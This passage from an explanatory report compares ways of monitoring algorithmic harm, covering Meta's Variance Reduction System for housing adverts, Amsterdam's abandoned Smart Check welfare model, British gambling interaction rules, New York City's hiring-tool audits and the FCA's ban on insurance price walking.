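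The danger of misusing a protective score is greatest where a company has no other way to find its vulnerable customers. The drinks retailer's bot already ranks dependent drinkers at the top, and SBG already had a model for customers with abnormally high activity. A protective score would give such a company's marketing department little new information to act on, so fear of misuse is a weak reason for that company not to build one.

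## Where monitoring has been tried, has it stopped the harm?

Monitoring has a mixed record. It made the audiences for Meta's housing adverts more balanced, although advertisers then reached fewer people for their money. It also led Amsterdam to drop a biased welfare model. New York City seems to have missed most of the apparent breaches of its law on auditing hiring software. Nobody seems to have shown how much Britain's gambling rules reduce losses. Britain's insurance regulator banned a pricing practice instead of asking firms to watch for harm.

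### How Meta rebalances an audience

In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta, alleging that its algorithms for choosing who saw housing adverts discriminated by race, sex and other protected traits. A court approved a settlement six days later. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*, Meta had to pay a civil penalty of $115,054, the most that housing law then allowed, and develop a Variance Reduction System (VRS) to reduce these disparities. The VRS mattered more than the penalty, which was trivial for a company of Meta's size.

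The VRS compares two shares. A group's *eligible ratio* is its share of all the advert views on Meta in the previous 30 days, counting only users who fit the advertiser's targeting. Its *delivery ratio* is its share of the views of this particular advert. The settlement calls the difference "variance", which is not the variance of statistics textbooks:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|, summed over the groups.

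Suppose women have an eligible ratio of 50% but get 60% of an advert's views. The variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10%, which means a tenth of the views would have to move from women to men.

Imana, Shen and colleagues explain how the system corrects the skew in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025). The VRS multiplies the bid that Meta's software makes for the advertiser by a number that can raise or lower it. In the earlier example of a warehouse job, a woman didn't see the advert because it was worth 0.5 cents and the best rival was worth 0.8 cents. A multiplier of 1.7 would raise its value to 0.85 cents, so she would see it. But the VRS could also balance the audience by cutting the advert's value for men from 1 cent to 0.7 cents, in which case neither the man nor the woman would see it.

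The part of the software that decides whether to raise or lower a bid doesn't receive the viewer's race or sex. It receives the latest measurement of variance and a numerical summary of the viewer, and uses past data to predict which change will reduce the variance. To measure variance, Meta uses the sex that people report and estimates race with BISG, the surname-and-address method described in the previous section. Meta adds random noise to protect privacy.

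### What the official reviewer could check

In January 2023, Meta agreed with the Justice Department that only a certain share of its housing adverts had to have a variance of at most 10%, and a certain share at most 5%. Guidehouse, a consulting firm, then checked Meta's results for each four-month period. The figures below, from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), cover adverts with more than 1,000 views between May and August 2024.

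| Limit on variance | Share of adverts that had to meet it | Share that did |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, at most 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, at most 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, at most 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, at most 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta also met the targets for adverts with at least 300 views, though its margin on race used to be narrow. In an earlier report, Guidehouse found that 81.3% of those adverts had a racial variance of at most 10%, against a target of 80.1%. By mid-2024 that share had risen to 83.8%.

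Guidehouse's results matched Meta's exactly, but it calculated them from totals that Meta had supplied for each advert, so the match confirms Meta's arithmetic but not the totals themselves. Guidehouse had no records of individual users from the period, so it tested the method on invented data. It found that the results depended partly on how confident Meta had to be before it assigned someone to a racial group. The count also left out some views, for instance when a user's sex was unknown. Guidehouse judged that none of this changed its verdict.

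Meta proposed this reviewer and pays it, with the Justice Department's consent. Imana and colleagues point out that the reviewer ran no adverts of its own and received no information about costs.

### Fewer people for the same money

Imana and colleagues ran each of six adverts with and without a housing label, because Meta appears to apply the VRS automatically to any advert that the advertiser labels as housing. They used no real housing adverts, because Meta requires the label on those. The six were for a hair product, golf, two education providers, insurance and a financial product. The researchers aimed them at equal numbers of Black and white men and women from North Carolina's voter records, spent $20 on each advert, and ran 36 pairs.

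In all 18 pairs that measured race, racial variance was above 10% without the VRS and below 10% with it. In 15 of them, the VRS brought it below 5%. Audiences were already fairly balanced by sex, so the VRS had less to correct there.

The researchers couldn't see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them by averaging the audiences of the adverts the VRS had adjusted. This tends to make those adverts look closer to the baseline than they may have been. But it can't explain why the hair product's audience was 60–65% Black without the VRS and 43–44% Black with it.

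With the VRS, the adverts reached 9.8% fewer people on average and cost 12% more per thousand people reached. In four of the six pairs for the hair product, both groups compared saw less of the advert. This is called *levelling down*, where a system closes a gap by giving the better-off group less without giving the other group more. A Black tenant looking for a flat doesn't benefit if the VRS only hides the advert from white tenants.

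The loss of reach resulted from how Meta built the VRS. Imana and colleagues also tried splitting an advert's budget between groups, which reached more people in every group than the VRS did, at a lower cost. Housing advertisers can't simply do this themselves, because Meta still doesn't let them choose their viewers' sex, according to its *Special Ad Categories*.

Meta announced in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) that it would extend the VRS to American job and credit adverts, but the settlement doesn't cover those, so nobody could hold it to the same limits there. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair product as a job or credit advert, its audience stayed 55–60% Black, much nearer to the result without the VRS. This was only one advert, run three times with each label, but it suggests that Meta corrected less where no court was checking.

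### How to meet the targets without helping many people

Meta could meet the agreed limits perfectly and still show an advert to far more men than women, because the limits count views rather than people. If it showed an advert once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, it would record no variance by sex.

The limits also give every advert equal weight, however many people see it. Imana and colleagues illustrated the problem with about 33,000 political adverts, for which Meta publishes spending and audience figures. Under the 81% target for race, a platform may leave 19% of its adverts unbalanced. If it chose the largest 19%, about 79% of all views would be of uncorrected adverts. Imana and colleagues don't claim that Meta did this, but the reviewer should check for it by comparing the sizes of the adverts that pass and fail. They also recommend counting the people reached, setting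 separate targets for large and small adverts, and guarding explicitly against levelling down.

Court supervision was due to run until 27 June 2026, according to the Justice Department. Nobody seems to have announced whether the VRS is still running. *2026 Out-Of-Cycle Changes* (2026), Meta's log for developers, lists no change to the rules for housing adverts up to 5 November. Between 28 June and 1 August, ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' online documents, recorded only two slightly altered sentences on Meta's help page about such adverts.

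That is weak evidence that the VRS is still in place, because these documents concern what advertisers may do. Meta could weaken the VRS without changing them, and advertisers couldn't tell from their bills. An outsider could check by repeating the paired adverts, which would cost $1,440 for all 72 at $20 each.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam had good reason to be careful with algorithms. An algorithm had played a leading part in a national scandal in which the authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of families of childcare benefits fraud. The Dutch government resigned over it. In Rotterdam, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, another algorithm ranked welfare recipients by details such as clothing and fluency in Dutch, and targeted single mothers with migrant backgrounds.

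From 2021, Amsterdam tried to do better with Smart Check, a model meant to help staff decide which welfare applications to investigate. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw got unusually full access to the project and published an investigation in 2025.

Amsterdam tested its welfare model before using it and found that it was biased. According to The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a commentary rather than original reporting, the model used 15 details that were not themselves sensitive, yet unfairly targeted migrants and men. The city then reweighted the training data, making some records count for more than others.

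An invented example shows how a common form of reweighting works. Suppose staff had marked 160 of 400 applications from migrants as suspicious (40%) and 120 of 600 from Dutch citizens (20%). The overall rate is 28%. An engineer can count each suspicious migrant application as 0.7 of a record and each suspicious Dutch one as 1.4, then count each remaining migrant application as 1.2 and each remaining Dutch one as 0.9. The migrants then have 112 suspicious records out of 400 and the Dutch have 168 out of 600, which are both 28%. Nationality no longer predicts suspicion in the weighted data, so training on it should not lead the model to treat nationality, or a proxy for it, as a sign of fraud.

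The weights balance only the traits that the engineer chose, and only in old records. They don't guarantee balance between men and women if the engineer left out sex, or among next year's applicants.

Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025) reports that when Amsterdam tried the corrected Smart Check model on real applications, it was still biased, including against women. The Digital Speaker adds that it now also singled out Dutch nationals. The city dropped the model, and the official Dutch register of algorithms lists it as out of use, with an end date of September 2023 (Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*).

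Monitoring worked here. The city measured how the model treated real applicants, found a fault that reweighting had not removed, and stopped using the model after a pilot instead of after years. The city spent roughly two years on this work and still had no fair model. Staff must still choose whom to investigate, and any bias in their choices may now get less attention than the model's did.

According to the Pulitzer Center, de Koning saw Smart Check as progress towards a fairer welfare system, while de Zwart thought no technical change could remove the risk to recipients' rights. One failed pilot can't settle that disagreement, but it does show that a city shouldn't rely on a model's good results on past records.

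### Gambling companies that monitor themselves

Amsterdam could drop its model without losing customers, but a British betting company that finds strong markers of harm has to stop marketing to some of the people who bet the most. The Gambling Commission requires this so that marketing and bonuses don't hurt those most at risk. According to CMS's *Gambling Commission Customer Interaction Guidance*, most of the current requirements took effect on 12 September 2022, and those on marketing and bonuses came later.

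In one enforcement case, a gambling operator did not identify customers in time when their behaviour showed strong signs of harm. Its only automatic controls were financial backstops, and nothing monitored customers' behaviour in real time. The operator also didn't evaluate whether its contacts with customers had changed their gambling, so it couldn't tell who needed further help.

Financial limits failed RTM too, because SBG had set them too high for someone on his income. Harris Hagan notes that the official guidance says thresholds should be realistic and based on average available income, and that it distinguishes disposable from discretionary income. Suppose a man has a disposable income of £1,800 a month after tax and spends £1,500 of it on rent, food and bills, leaving £300 of discretionary income. A limit of £1,000 a month looks moderate compared with his disposable income, but it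 would let him lose more than three times what he can spare.

The rules require operators to find out how their actions affect customers. Those results, if published, might show whether the monitoring works. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much the marketing stop reduces losses. Comparing losses before and after it took effect would be unreliable because the stop applies to every licensed online operator, which leaves no similar group of companies for comparison.

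A better method would be to compare the losses of customers just above and just below an operator's threshold for "strong" signs, as an inspector could do with the offers they get. If the marketing stop works, customers just above the threshold should lose noticeably less than those just below it. Operators already have the data, but they lose revenue from every customer they place above the threshold, so they have little reason to publish evidence that it should be lower.

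### New York City's audits

New York City requires an outside audit of automated hiring tools, but the employer hires the auditor. Since 5 July 2023, employers that use an automated tool to screen people for jobs in the city have had to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Langley's *NYC Local Law 144* lists penalties of $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

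The law sets no maximum gap between groups. An employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool, though the result might embarrass the employer or help rejected applicants sue. The law therefore depends on employers publishing their audits.

In December 2025 the State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, reported on how well the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. His auditors looked at 32 companies and found 17 potential breaches where the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) quotes the audit as calling enforcement "ineffective" because the department had problems handling complaints and reviewed companies inaccurately. The department also kept incomplete records and did little to look for breaches unprompted,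 according to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

The 17 are only potential breaches, because an outsider can't easily tell whether an employer with no published audit broke the law or doesn't use such a tool. Still, breaking the law appears to have been cheap. Even for a company the department reviews, the expected fine for a first violation is about $29 if the department notices one breach in 17.

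The department has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, so enforcement may improve. That would produce more audits, but not necessarily fairer hiring. To find out whether the law makes hiring fairer, someone would have to track the same employers' results from year to year and see whether those with large gaps change or drop their tools.

### Banning the outcome in insurance

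British insurers used to raise prices each year for customers who renewed. The practice, called price walking, made money from people who didn't shop around. Firms also made it harder for customers to switch, according to HFW's *FCA focus on retail insurance*.

Since 1 January 2022, the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates insurers' conduct, has banned them from charging a customer more to renew home or motor insurance than they would charge her as a new customer. It imposed this ban instead of asking insurers to monitor their pricing models for harm to loyal customers.

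The ban makes some people worse off. Suppose an insurer charges £300 in a customer's first year and £60 more each year after that, and has equal numbers of customers in their first, second, third and fourth years. To earn the same revenue from a single price, it would have to charge everyone £390. A fourth-year customer would save £90, and a customer who used to switch every year would pay £90 more. In *General Insurance Pricing*, the FCA said it wanted to end price walking without significantly raising prices for new customers, though it expected the unsustainably cheap introductory offers to disappear.

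The FCA also expected customers as a whole to gain, and forecast that they would save £4.2 billion over ten years, £2.5 billion of it on motor insurance. The FCA's *Evaluation Paper 25/2* assesses the ban's effect on price walking, prices, product quality and the costs of switching. Insurance prices have risen in recent years for other reasons, so customers could be paying more than in 2021 even if the ban has saved them money. To estimate the saving, the FCA has to compare what customers paid with what they would have paid without the ban.

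The rule is much easier to apply than a duty to look for vulnerable people. Nobody has to define vulnerability or understand the insurer's model, and a customer who renews from habit gets the same protection as one who is too ill to compare prices. An inspector needs only two prices for each customer, but the insurer calculates one of them, the price it would have charged her as a new customer. Intelligent Insurer's *UK insurers talk the talk on fair pricing* reports that when the FCA examined firms' records of compliance, many explained their approach clearly but key evidence was often missing.

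A ban on one practice may also fail to stop similar ones. For example, a firm with no history on a new customer might use a model to predict from other details that she will never shop around, and quote her a high price from the start. Competition should limit this, since many new customers are comparing quotes at the time.

A similar rule would make the imaginary drinks retailer send all its customers the same offers. In the voucher example, its profit would fall from £400 to £20. Neither the retailer nor a regulator would need a list of dependent drinkers. But those 50 customers would keep getting vouchers as long as the mailing still made a profit, and everyone else would lose personal offers they might have liked.

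### Who could see the data and who could stop the system

| | Who checks | What they can see | Who can stop the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's VRS | A firm that Meta proposed and pays | Totals supplied by Meta | Meta, under court supervision until June 2026 |
| Amsterdam's welfare model | The city | Its own tests and the pilot | The city |
| Gambling rules | The operator, and sometimes the regulator | Each customer's behaviour | The operator, which the regulator can penalise |
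| New York's audits | An auditor whom the employer hires | The tool's results, once a year | The employer, which the city can fine |
| Insurance ban | The insurer and the FCA | Prices and the insurer's records | The FCA, by enforcing the ban |

The people with the best data mostly worked for the organisation that ran the system. This caused little trouble in Amsterdam, where the city wanted a fair model and earned nothing from an unfair one. It is a bigger problem in gambling, where the same company monitors the customers, decides which signs of harm count as strong, and makes more money if it decides that few do.

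Imana and colleagues were independent of Meta and had no inside data, but they found the loss of reach, which the official reviewer had no figures on. They suggest that official reviewers should run test adverts as well. A reviewer who could also see Meta's internal records could check whether its totals were right and whether it had left the largest adverts uncorrected.

Independent monitoring and good data don't help much if nobody has to act on the findings. The New York auditor can report a large gap but can't make the employer close it. The researchers who tested the VRS could only publish their results. Amsterdam had the data and the authority to switch its model off, and was the only one of the five to do so. But it also had less to lose than a betting company would, so we can't tell from this case how much its authority mattered.

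Britain's gambling and insurance regulators come closest to being both independent and powerful, because companies need their permission to trade. But they rely heavily on companies' own records, and often see them late. For example, the betting operator's customers had already been gambling without real-time controls by the time anyone established that it had none.
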